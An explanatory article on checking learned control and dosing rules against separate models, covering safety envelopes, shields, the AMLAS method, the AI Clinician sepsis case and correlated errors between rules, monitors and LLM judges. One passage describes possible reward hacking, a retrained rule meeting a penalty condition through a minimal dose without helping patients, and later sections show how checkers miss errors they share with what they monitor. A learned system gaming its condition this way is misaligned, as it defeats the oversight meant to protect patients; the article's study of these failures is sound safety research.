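# Checking learned decision rules and controllers against an independent model before they act

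## What it means to check a learned decision rule against a separate model

A learned decision rule maps observed situations to actions. An algorithm fits it to data or finds it by trial and error. Researchers also call it a policy, and engineers call it a controller when it drives a physical system. It may set the dose from an infusion pump, steer a car or move a robot arm. It can outperform a hand-written rule, but its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of fitted numbers, and nobody can tell from them what it will do in every situation. One way to gain confidence in the rule is to test it against a checking model, a separate description of how actions change the patient, the machine or the surroundings, and to let it act only where its actions have acceptable results in that model.

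The physical system, which control engineers call the plant, moves from its state $x_k$ at step $k$ to $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, where $u_k$ is the action and $w_k$ stands for disturbances such as a gust of wind or a meal. The rule $\pi$ supplies the action, $u_k = \pi(x_k)$. In practice people know $f$ only in part or not at all, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026). Whoever checks the rule therefore has to use an approximation $\hat f$, which is the checking model.

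Suppose a car is approaching a wall. The plant is the car, its tyres and the road. In the checking model, full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, so stopping from speed $v$ takes $v^2/16$ metres, or 25 metres from 20 m/s (72 km/h). The safety specification, a precise statement of what is unacceptable, is that the car must never touch the wall. Checking only this condition at each moment is not enough, because the car can satisfy it when a crash is already unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. A more useful boundary is the safety envelope, the set of states from which the car can still avoid harm according to the checking model. Here, those are the states in which the distance to the wall is at least $v^2/16$ metres. From each state in the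 envelope, some permitted action must keep the next state in it too.

A learned rule that sets an insulin pump from glucose readings has the same structure. The plant is the patient's body, and the specification might be that glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL. Insulin keeps working for hours after the pump delivers it, so a patient with a normal reading may already be outside the envelope if the last few doses were large and there is no food at hand. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action can break no constraint now and still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

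### Why good scores on held-out data do not settle safety

The usual way to test a learned rule is to hold back part of the data, run the rule on it, and compare the outputs with the recorded answers. This works well for a rule that only labels pictures. But a rule that acts also changes the inputs it receives next, and the held-back data contain only situations that someone else's actions produced.

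The difference can be large in driving. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. Four of them had scores on a benchmark of four-second plans made from recorded frames, where they succeeded on 86–95% of turns under a strict criterion. When all six drove the car themselves in photorealistic simulation, they passed 36% of turns on average under a looser criterion, and the best passed 68%. In the benchmark, every frame came from a place that a human driver had reached, so no model had to recover from its own mistakes. Rotating the car by only 4 degrees at the entry to the junction made the tested models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Correcting the plans for the car's small heading error turned about half of the failures into passes.

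*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some smooth, stable systems, a simple rule that imitates an expert can make larger errors in operation than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, fifty steps multiply it by about 117. This is a worst case, and real systems often behave better. For example, on straight road, most of the models Gao and colleagues tested steered back after drifting.

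Some scores computed from recorded data predict driving quality in simulation better than others. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results and found no significant relation between plain distance from the recorded path and driving quality in simulation across seven planners. A score that ignores that distance and instead rates collisions, road departures, progress and comfort ranked eight planners much as simulation did (a rank correlation of 0.90). That is a small sample, and a score can rank planners roughly correctly without showing much about how often the best of them fails. Rankings can also be wrong when deciding whether to release an update. In *ContinualDrive* (2026), two release tests based on path error each approved six of twelve updates to one planner. Together they approved seven different updates,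 all of which scored worse in simulation than the planner before the update, though the drop was statistically detectable in only three.

In medicine, applying a decision rule changes patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the two groups are equal in size and that, when everyone is treated, 70% of patients with slow tumours and 50% of those with fast tumours survive. Without treatment, survival with a fast tumour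 falls to 30%. The chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting half, then rises from 0.60 to 0.70 once the hospital adopts it. The model looks better because some patients die who would have survived under the old policy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient feature, that good performance on historical data does not guarantee that acting on a model will help, even when the data come from other hospitals.

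Rare harms are also difficult to rule out by testing, because showing that a failure rate is low takes many runs. If $N$ independent runs produce no failure, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the true failure probability is below $1-\delta^{1/N}$. For a simulated robot, *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 failure-free runs are enough to put the failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, and that a single failure raises the required number of runs to 77. Road deaths are so rare that Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that autonomous cars would need hundreds of millions of miles of test driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites one of their figures, 275 million miles without a fatal failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.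 For some harmful actions, the existing data contain few or no examples. Doctors seldom give a dose they believe to be dangerous, so if a learned rule recommends one, there are almost no records for evaluating that recommendation.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a common mathematical way to describe what each action leads to, which a held-out score does not capture. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state $s$ and action $a$, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of every possible next state $s'$. Most versions add a reward or a cost for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

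Here is a two-state MDP for the insulin pump, with invented probabilities and steps of one hour.

| State now | Dose | Chance of "stable" next | Chance of "low glucose" next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Standard | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Stable | Raised | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Low glucose | Standard | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Low glucose | Raised | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Suppose the specification is that a patient who starts out stable has at most a 10% chance of low glucose at any time in the next eight hours. A rule that always gives the standard dose meets it, since $1-0.99^8$ is 7.7%. A rule that always gives the raised dose does not (33.7%), and neither does one that raises the dose for just one of the eight hours (11.5%). A specification can instead assign a penalty to every hour of low glucose and cap the expected total, which turns the model into what Schoellig and colleagues call a constrained MDP. That is often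 easier to work with, but it limits only the average, so a rule can meet it even if a few patients do very badly.

The table also does not distinguish a patient who has just had three raised doses from one who has had none, although the insulin from those doses is still active. This kind of fault matters throughout the subject. Adding the amount of active insulin to the state fixes it, but makes the model larger, with more probabilities to estimate, many of them from few patients.

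### Before release, at each action and in staged trials

Before release, developers can use a checking model to prove properties of a learned rule, to simulate its behavior, or to estimate its effects from records. A proof covers every run that the model allows. Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) presents a logic that expresses this as $P \rightarrow [\alpha]Q$, meaning that if condition $P$ holds at the start, then $Q$ holds after every run of system $\alpha$. The model usually has to be simple for such a proof to be possible. Simulation can include far more detail, such as traffic, camera images or meals, but it covers only a sample of runs, so finding rare failures takes many simulated runs, just as it takes many real ones. Estimates from records concern real patients, but they depend on the assumption that there is no confounding by unrecorded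 factors, which are factors that influence both the treatment and the outcome.

None of these checks replaces testing on the hardware. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe how one team checked a robot arm for capturing space debris against 20 requirements, using static proofs, run-time monitors, a simulator and a physical test rig. Some requirements that had looked satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the equipment on the rig.

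A check can also run each time the learned rule proposes an action. A safety filter passes the proposed command on if the checking model predicts that the system will stay inside the envelope, and otherwise alters or replaces it. When the model has discrete states and actions, as in the table above, the filter is called a shield. In the Simplex architecture, a well-known type of safety filter, a simple verified controller takes over from the complicated one. The supervised controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident in which an F-16 student pilot passed out in a hard turn and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

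Designers can verify a filter without analysing the learned rule, and they do not have to repeat the verification when somebody retrains the rule. But the filter does not show that the rule performs its task well. It also needs a correct reading of the present state and a safe action that is still available. It suits a car, where harm follows a bad command within seconds, better than a cancer treatment whose effects take months to appear.

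In staged trials, the rule acts on a few real patients or machines first and on more later. Before the trial, its organizers record what the checking model predicts, such as how often the filter should intervene or how many patients should have low glucose, and then compare this with what happens. The prediction has to account for treatment, which can prevent the event being predicted. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the fall doesn't happen, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. They recommend trials that randomly assign whole units, hospitals or teams to work with or without the model, because such trials measure the effect on patients directly. They acknowledge that these trials are expensive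 and can take years, by which time practice may have changed. A trial with a few thousand patients will also probably miss a harm that affects one in a hundred thousand.

### Guarantees about the model and guarantees about the world

A proof of safety is a theorem about the checking model. It applies to the plant only to the extent that the plant behaves as the model allows. Platzer illustrates this with a model of a bouncing ball in a file called bouncing-ball.kyx. Renaming the file car.kyx and proving the model safe does not make any car safer. The model is also inaccurate for real balls, because it assumes that a ball loses no speed when it bounces. A run-time monitor derived from the model reports a violation as soon as it is used on a real ball.

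In the example of the car and the wall, such a gap can cause a crash. Suppose a filter lets the learned rule drive at 20 m/s until the car is 25 metres from the wall, the last point at which it can still stop according to the model, and then brakes fully. In the model, the car stops just short of the wall. On a wet road where it slows by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs 50 metres to stop and hits the wall at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h. The proof is valid, but it relies on stronger braking than the car could achieve on the wet road.

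*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) accepts that every model deviates from the real system to some extent, and adds monitors that check during operation whether the latest measurements fit the model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes that a bad command is recoverable if the monitor catches it before it reaches the actuators. But a monitor can detect a mismatch between the model and the physics only after the mismatch has affected the system's behaviour. On the wet road, a monitor would detect the weak braking almost at once, but only 25 metres would remain and stopping would take nearly 50.

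Engineers can also build the uncertainty into the model and require safety for every braking strength between 4 and 8. The guarantee then covers the wet road. It does not cover ice or a faulty distance sensor. It also does not cover a child who runs out in front of the wall, because the specification includes only the wall. A separate model does not help if it repeats the rule's mistake, a problem known as shared error.

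### Missed harms and needless blocks

Any check can miss a harm by passing a harmful action, or cause a needless block by stopping a harmless one. A stricter check usually misses fewer harms but causes more needless blocks. For example, the filter that allows for a wet road also starts braking 50 metres from the wall on dry days, when 25 would be enough.

When harmful actions are rare, needless blocks can far outnumber useful ones even if the check is accurate. Suppose 100 of every million proposed actions are harmful, and a check blocks 99% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It misses one harmful action and makes about 10,100 blocks, only 99 of which prevent harm. Staff who see a hundred false alarms for every true one may well start to override the check.

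Caution can also lower performance when it is built into the rule itself. Wang and colleagues compared eight planners, and one called SafeDrive scored best on avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It came third on the recorded-data score and fifth in simulation, which they attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. Software that screens the output of language models has the same trade-off. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe thresholds that either let harmful text through or block legitimate requests.

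The harm from a needless block depends on what happens instead. A warehouse robot that stops for no reason loses a few seconds. In the radiotherapy example, the harm came from withholding a treatment, so a check that blocked treatment whenever its prediction was uncertain would have injured the same patients. For a medical rule, the checking model has to predict the result of doing nothing as accurately as the result of acting.

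## Turning hazards into conditions that can be checked

A check can block a harmful action only if someone has written down which actions are harmful, in terms that a computer can evaluate from the data it has. Engineers and domain experts start with a list of harms, trace each one back to the states and actions that can cause it, and write a condition that is true or false at every step. Then they choose the numbers in the condition and record the cases in which it gives the wrong answer.

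Safety engineers often list the harms by going through a system with a fixed set of prompts. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, did this for a learned rule that recommends drug doses in sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Sepsis can lower blood pressure dangerously, and doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. A team of engineers and an intensive care consultant asked what would happen if a vasopressor was given late, not given at all, or given to a patient who didn't need it, or if the drug or dose was wrong. They skipped the prompt "early" because researchers are still studying whether earlier vasopressors help. One of the six hazards they found was a sudden change between consecutive doses, which can make blood pressure rise or fall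 sharply.

The team then worked backwards through the ward's procedure and found 19 possible causes of a sudden change. These included a kinked line, a nurse's miscalculation and a doctor who trusts the computer too readily. Only five were in the design of the learned rule. For these, the team required that sudden changes in the recommended dose be close to clinicians' practice, and tested for changes of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). In the records of 2,160 test patients, the doctors made such a change for 3% of patients and the original rule recommended one for 35%. Jia and colleagues gave the rule the change in dose as an extra input and penalised large jumps in training, which cut the rule's figure to 8%. They judged that this met the requirement, which did not define "close" numerically, although 8% is nearly three times the doctors' rate.

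### The AMLAS method

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method from the University of York for organising this work. In the first two stages, developers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements depend on the learned component, and translate those into requirements that they can test on it. The other four stages cover data, training, verification and deployment. If any stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one. Each stage ends with a written argument and its evidence, which together form a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, the process yields 34 pieces of evidence.

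Translating hazards into testable requirements is the hard part. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. Its image model draws boxes around people, so the requirement becomes that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A tester can measure this, but it relates only indirectly to injuries. The guidance suggests setting the acceptable level of risk by looking at the performance of an existing system, consulting published standards, or asking people who know the setting well. It also requires developers to record their assumptions and monitor them in use. For example, if they have verified a pedestrian detector only for daylight, the car should measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets dark. The verification team must be independent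 and keep its test data away from the developers.

AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given. If nobody listed a hazard at that level, the later stages may never test for it, however carefully the team follows them.

The 2021 guidance deals mainly with components that learn from labelled examples. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt the guidance to rules learned by trial and error, where a sequence of actions may cause harm even though no single action looks wrong. They demonstrate their version on a simulated delivery vehicle.

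| | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal before its energy runs out | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones | at most 20 steps | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed from random starts but failed two requirements when it started close to the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the planning stage. The success rates are too close to 60% to support a firm conclusion, since even with 1,000 trials the margin of error is about three percentage points. The figures for unsafe zones have a more basic problem, because the requirement limits the time on each mission but the tests report an average over missions. If half the missions spent no time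 in the zones and half spent 31 steps there, the average would be 15.5, but half the missions would break the limit.

Translating requirements into formulas can also go wrong. Imrie and colleagues built a Markov model of the vehicle and wrote the requirements as properties for a program to check. In the printed version, code 2 stands for a collision and code 3 for reaching the goal, but the first property requires code 2 with a probability of at least 0.6. Read literally, this property requires the vehicle to crash on most missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a misprint. But a checking program evaluates whatever formula it receives, so somebody has to compare the formula with the original requirement.

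### Four conditions for a sepsis rule

Researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician in 2018. It is a rule for dosing fluids and vasopressors in sepsis, learned from hospital records. Festor, Jia and colleagues applied AMLAS to it in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). They had neither an expert consensus on dosing nor a simulator good enough to explore the limits of safety, so they used clinicians' opinion and the medical literature to choose four scenarios of extreme underdosing or overdosing.

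In the table, "pressure" is mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, is a rough sign of how full the circulation is. Both are in mmHg.

| Scenario | Patient's state | Flagged choice | Decision points in this state | Clinicians made the flagged choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL/hour of fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
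| B | Pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | Pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose (over 240 mL/hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Festor and colleagues counted flagged choices over 984,269 decision points in the records. Clinicians made 21,489 of them (2.2%) and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079 (2.0%). The four rows of the table add up to 1,000 more than the clinicians' total, perhaps because one decision can fall under two scenarios. When the researchers varied the blood pressure thresholds, the AI Clinician still made fewer flagged choices than the clinicians in scenarios A, B and D. The difference in scenario C was not statistically significant.

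They then retrained the rule with a new reward. The original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. The new one also subtracted 30 points for every flagged choice, a figure they found by trial and error. The retrained rule made 18,929 flagged choices (1.9%), 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

### A penalty in training and a hard block

Compared with the original rule, retraining removed 1,150 flagged choices out of 20,079, or about 6%. The other 94% or so remained. A penalty makes a flagged choice less attractive, but the rule can still make it. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward that the rule expects if it gives dose $a$ in state $s$ and continues as usual, before subtracting any penalty for $a$ itself. If $a$ is flagged and $b$ is the best unflagged dose, the rule still prefers $a$ whenever

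$$Q(s,a) - 30 > Q(s,b).$$

A hard block takes $a$ off the list in state $s$, however large $Q(s,a)$ is.

The way the rule groups patients may have weakened the penalty further. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the AI Clinician divides each patient's record into four-hour blocks and assigns each block to one of 750 states. Patients with pressures of 54 and 60 can therefore share a state and get the same recommendation. If one in ten recorded uses of a dose in some state met a flagged condition, the average penalty on that dose would be 3 points instead of 30. A larger penalty would probably remove more flagged choices, but it would also make the rule less likely to recommend that dose in the other nine cases. Festor and colleagues don't say why so many flagged choices remained, so this is only a possible explanation.

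A hard block would bring the count to zero by definition, if it used each patient's own measurements and left at least one permitted dose. Shields, covered below, extend this idea to actions that cause harm some steps later. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), written by two members of the team, the hazard Jia had identified was that no hard-coded rules stopped the AI Clinician from making obviously dangerous decisions. The team responded with penalties rather than hard-coded rules, so the retrained rule still lacked this safeguard.

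The rule's estimated value, calculated from past records, fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, compared with 0 for the clinicians. The first value counts only survival, while the second also subtracts the penalties, so the 9.5-point drop can't be read as performance given up for safety. If the retrained rule made one flagged choice for every three patients, the penalties alone would lower its value by about 10 points, with no change in survival. Festor and colleagues point out that the penalties were bound to lower the estimate. They also conclude that the rule became safer without losing much performance, but the two values aren't enough to support that conclusion. Scoring both rules on survival alone would have been a fairer test.

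### Choices that doctors may have had reasons for

Some of the flagged choices were probably right, which is a reason against a hard block. Clinicians gave little or no treatment for more than half of the lowest pressures in scenario A. Unless they neglected very sick patients on a large scale, the condition also picks out patients who didn't need treatment, and Festor and colleagues found signs that it does. Clinicians were more likely to make the flagged choice for patients with less organ failure and lower lactate (a sign of poor circulation when high), so they may have tolerated a low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose active treatment had been limited or withdrawn, but say some dying patients remained in the data. Some patients with a brain haemorrhage need an abnormally high pressure, and a block on scenario B could deny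 it to them.

The thresholds are also open to dispute. The traditional target for mean arterial pressure in sepsis is above 65 mmHg, but *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports a growing view that no single target suits every patient. The choice of threshold can also make a learned rule look better than it is. *ABC'S of AI* criticises a study that compared a learned rule for starting vasopressin, another vasopressor, with simple rules such as waiting until the norepinephrine dose passes 0.7 µg/kg/min. It suggests that 0.25 would be a more realistic comparison.

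Festor and colleagues counted how often each decision-maker broke the conditions but did not measure what happened to patients after flagged and unflagged choices, so their counts do not establish how much harm the violations caused. A sensible response is to write the known exceptions into the condition, for example by exempting patients with a documented reason for a high pressure target. This works only if staff record the reason in a form the software can read. Otherwise a doctor has to be able to override the block.

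Later work by the same group tested doctors' reactions to unsafe advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care doctors each assessed six simulated patients and saw a dose recommendation for each. The researchers had made up the recommendations, and two of the six were extreme underdoses or overdoses. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to give them automatically. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that doctors who tried out the cases before the experiment agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. Yet the doctors in the study prescribed widely different doses for the same patient. Specialists seem to agree much more about which doses are extreme than about which dose is right, which is an argument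 for limiting hard blocks to extremes. The group has also run the AI Clinician on batches of patient data shown to off-duty doctors. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a trial record, lists a bedside study in four intensive care units as not yet recruiting.

### Meeting the condition while the harm still occurs

Conditions that cover only extremes still allow a lot of harm. A patient with a pressure of 56 can go without any treatment for hours and never fall under scenario A. Scenario D allows 230 mL/hour, or 5.5 litres a day, for a patient who has already accumulated more than 10 litres of fluid. None of the four scenarios covers the sudden dose changes that Jia and colleagues studied, and their own limit, a change of 0.75 µg/kg/min, also misses a large jump. The rule they studied chooses among five vasopressor dose levels, and moving from the second-lowest (median 0.04) to the highest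 (median 0.786) is a change of 0.746, just under the limit.

Training a rule against a condition can steer it into gaps in what the condition covers. Imrie and colleagues warn of reward hacking, in which a rule earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. After retraining, the AI Clinician recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. Festor and colleagues think this probably corrected for untreated low blood pressure, and they may be right. But scenario A applies only when the vasopressor dose is zero, so the smallest dose on the list avoids the penalty whether or not it raises the patient's blood pressure. The number of flagged choices would be the same in both cases. To distinguish them, the condition would have to cover the patient's blood pressure in the hours after the dose, and checking that before anyone gives the drug requires a model of how the patient will respond.

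## Choosing a checking model that does not share the rule's mistakes

A checking model can come from the laws of physics, counts of past events, equations describing the body, clinical trials or a neural network trained on records. Overall accuracy matters for all of these, but the model also has to be right in the cases where the learned rule is wrong.

### Five kinds of checking model

For cars and robot arms, engineers can usually write down the equations of motion and put bounds on what they do not know. The check computes every next state that the bounds allow, $\{\hat f(x,u,w) : w \in W\}$, where $W$ is the set of disturbances considered, and passes action $u$ only if all those states are acceptable. This needs no records of past harm, but someone has to justify the choice of $W$. If conditions fall outside $W$, as ice did in the braking example, the guarantee no longer applies. If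 $W$ is very wide, the check permits almost nothing. For example, if the check must allow for ice that limits braking to 1 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s must start braking 200 metres from the wall.

The transition probabilities in a Markov decision process come from counting what followed each action in each state, which takes a lot of data. The AI Clinician's 750 patient states and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose make 18,750 state-action pairs. Spread evenly, the 984,269 decision points that Festor and colleagues examined would give about 52 examples of each pair. Even if none of the 52 ended in harm, the true risk could be as high as 5.6% (at 95% confidence). The doses that doctors avoid, which most need checking, have far fewer examples.

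Physiological simulators replace counts with equations, such as one for how fast the body clears a drug. They can predict the effect of a dose that no doctor has given, which is one reason developers test insulin controllers on simulated patients. But the equations need different parameters for each patient, and they omit whatever the modellers did not know or could not measure.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets a treatment, so the sickest patients do not end up mostly in one group. A causal model built on trials therefore avoids the confounding that affects hospital records, but it covers few situations. *EHR-MPC* (Pickard, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that after more than 60 randomised trials of corticosteroids in sepsis, doctors still disagree about which patients should receive them, when and at what dose. Causal models also may not supply the long simulated trajectories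 needed to check a sequence of doses, according to *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It can use camera images or entire hospital records, which are too complicated for hand-written equations. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a simulator built from physics, which may come with explicit conditions for its validity. With a learned model, users have to assume that the training data were adequate and that the patterns in them carry over to new cases. The model is least reliable for actions that are rare in the data, and it may give no sign of this.

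### How many errors get past the check

Suppose a rule makes a harmful error once in 1,000 decisions. If a check misses 5% of those errors, one gets through in every 20,000 decisions. If it misses 60% because it learned from the same data as the rule, one gets through in about every 1,700. The important number is therefore the proportion of the rule's actual errors that the check misses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of software agents built on language models, recommends measuring this proportion because a check with good overall accuracy can still miss many of the rule's errors.

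Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, shows how this can happen, using a model that software researchers developed in the 1980s. Let $b(x)$ be the probability that the rule errs in situation $x$, and $t(x)$ the probability that the check misses the error if there is one. Even if the two fail independently within each situation, the overall probability that an error escapes is

$$P_{\text{escape}} = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t).$$

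The covariance is positive when situations that are hard for the rule are also hard for the check. Suppose 1% of patients have a condition that is rare in the training records. The rule errs for 6% of these patients and 0.04% of the others, or about once per 1,000 decisions overall. The check would miss 97% of errors in these patients and 4% in the others. Its miss rate averaged over all patients is 4.9%, but it misses 60% of all the rule's errors because most of them occur in patients with the rare condition.

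Ghanem proposes dividing the check's miss rate on the rule's own errors by its miss rate on errors that testers planted independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. Here the ratio would be about 12 if the testers planted errors evenly among patients. Finding enough of the rule's own errors is difficult. To show with 95% confidence that a check misses fewer than 5% of them, testers need 59 known errors, and the check must catch them all. If the rule makes one error per 1,000 decisions, finding 59 takes about 59,000 decisions with established right answers.

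Developers can also look for shared causes of error before they have this much data. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| What the rule and the check share | How both can be wrong together | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Both learn from records in which mostly dying patients got high doses | Use trial results or laboratory measurements |
| Assumptions | Both assume that the road is dry | Take braking limits from tests on wet roads |
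| Sensors | A glucose sensor reads too high, so both treat the patient as safe | Give the check a second sensor |
| Code | Both use a routine that confuses milligrams with micrograms | Write the conversion separately for the check |
| People | One team misreads the requirement and builds the mistake into both | Have another team work from the original hazard list |

A checking model can be independent of the rule in one respect but not in another. A check bought from another company is built by different people and uses some different code, but Ghanem notes that two companies' models may have learned from much the same public data. In their review, Wang and colleagues warn that a safety filter can repeat the planner's error if the two share a corrupted camera stream, map or internal state. Even a physics-based filter with perfect equations would fail in this way.

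### Evidence that separate checks fail together

By the 1980s, some safety-critical systems, such as the flap controls of the Airbus A310, ran two separately written programs and compared their outputs. The case for this relied on the assumption that programmers working separately make mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

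On a million random inputs, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent, and eight failed together on two inputs. Some of the shared mistakes were simple oversights in geometry. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. One program failed on 37 inputs for this reason, and another program failed on the same 37.

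About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch one person's slips more easily than common misunderstandings, leaving the shared faults in the finished programs. The programs they tested were small, addressed a single problem, and were mostly written by people with little professional experience, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere. They concluded only that redundancy may give less reliability than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, go further and argue that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need.

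Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. Yet two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ when the points form an obtuse triangle. Programs in all three languages and from several companies' agents made this mistake.

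Taking a majority vote among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, a single bad program accounted for more than half of the failures before voting, and two good programs can easily outvote it. Of all the groups of three, 68% never failed. The rest failed on about 415 inputs each, because at least two members made the same mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently.

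AI models that judge answers instead of writing code also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus the 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

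Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, were right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If the rule has error rate $p_R$, the check has error rate $p_C$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the check is wrong in this proportion of the cases where the rule is wrong:

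$$p_C + \rho\sqrt{\frac{p_C(1-p_C)(1-p_R)}{p_R}}.$$

With both error rates at 8%, this gives about 60%, the same as in the example of the unusual patients. Smaller, openly available models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the stronger models. By the same formula, a weak model would miss about 45% of a strong model's errors, fewer than another strong model would, but it would also reject about a third of the correct answers, compared with 3 or 4% for the strong checker. Independence here reduces missed harms but causes many more needless blocks.

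Adding checkers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. By a standard approximation, $n$ checkers whose errors have average correlation $\bar\rho$ provide as much evidence as $n/(1+(n-1)\bar\rho)$ independent ones. The ten smaller judges in the main experiment by Hossain and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine was equivalent to about two independent judges.

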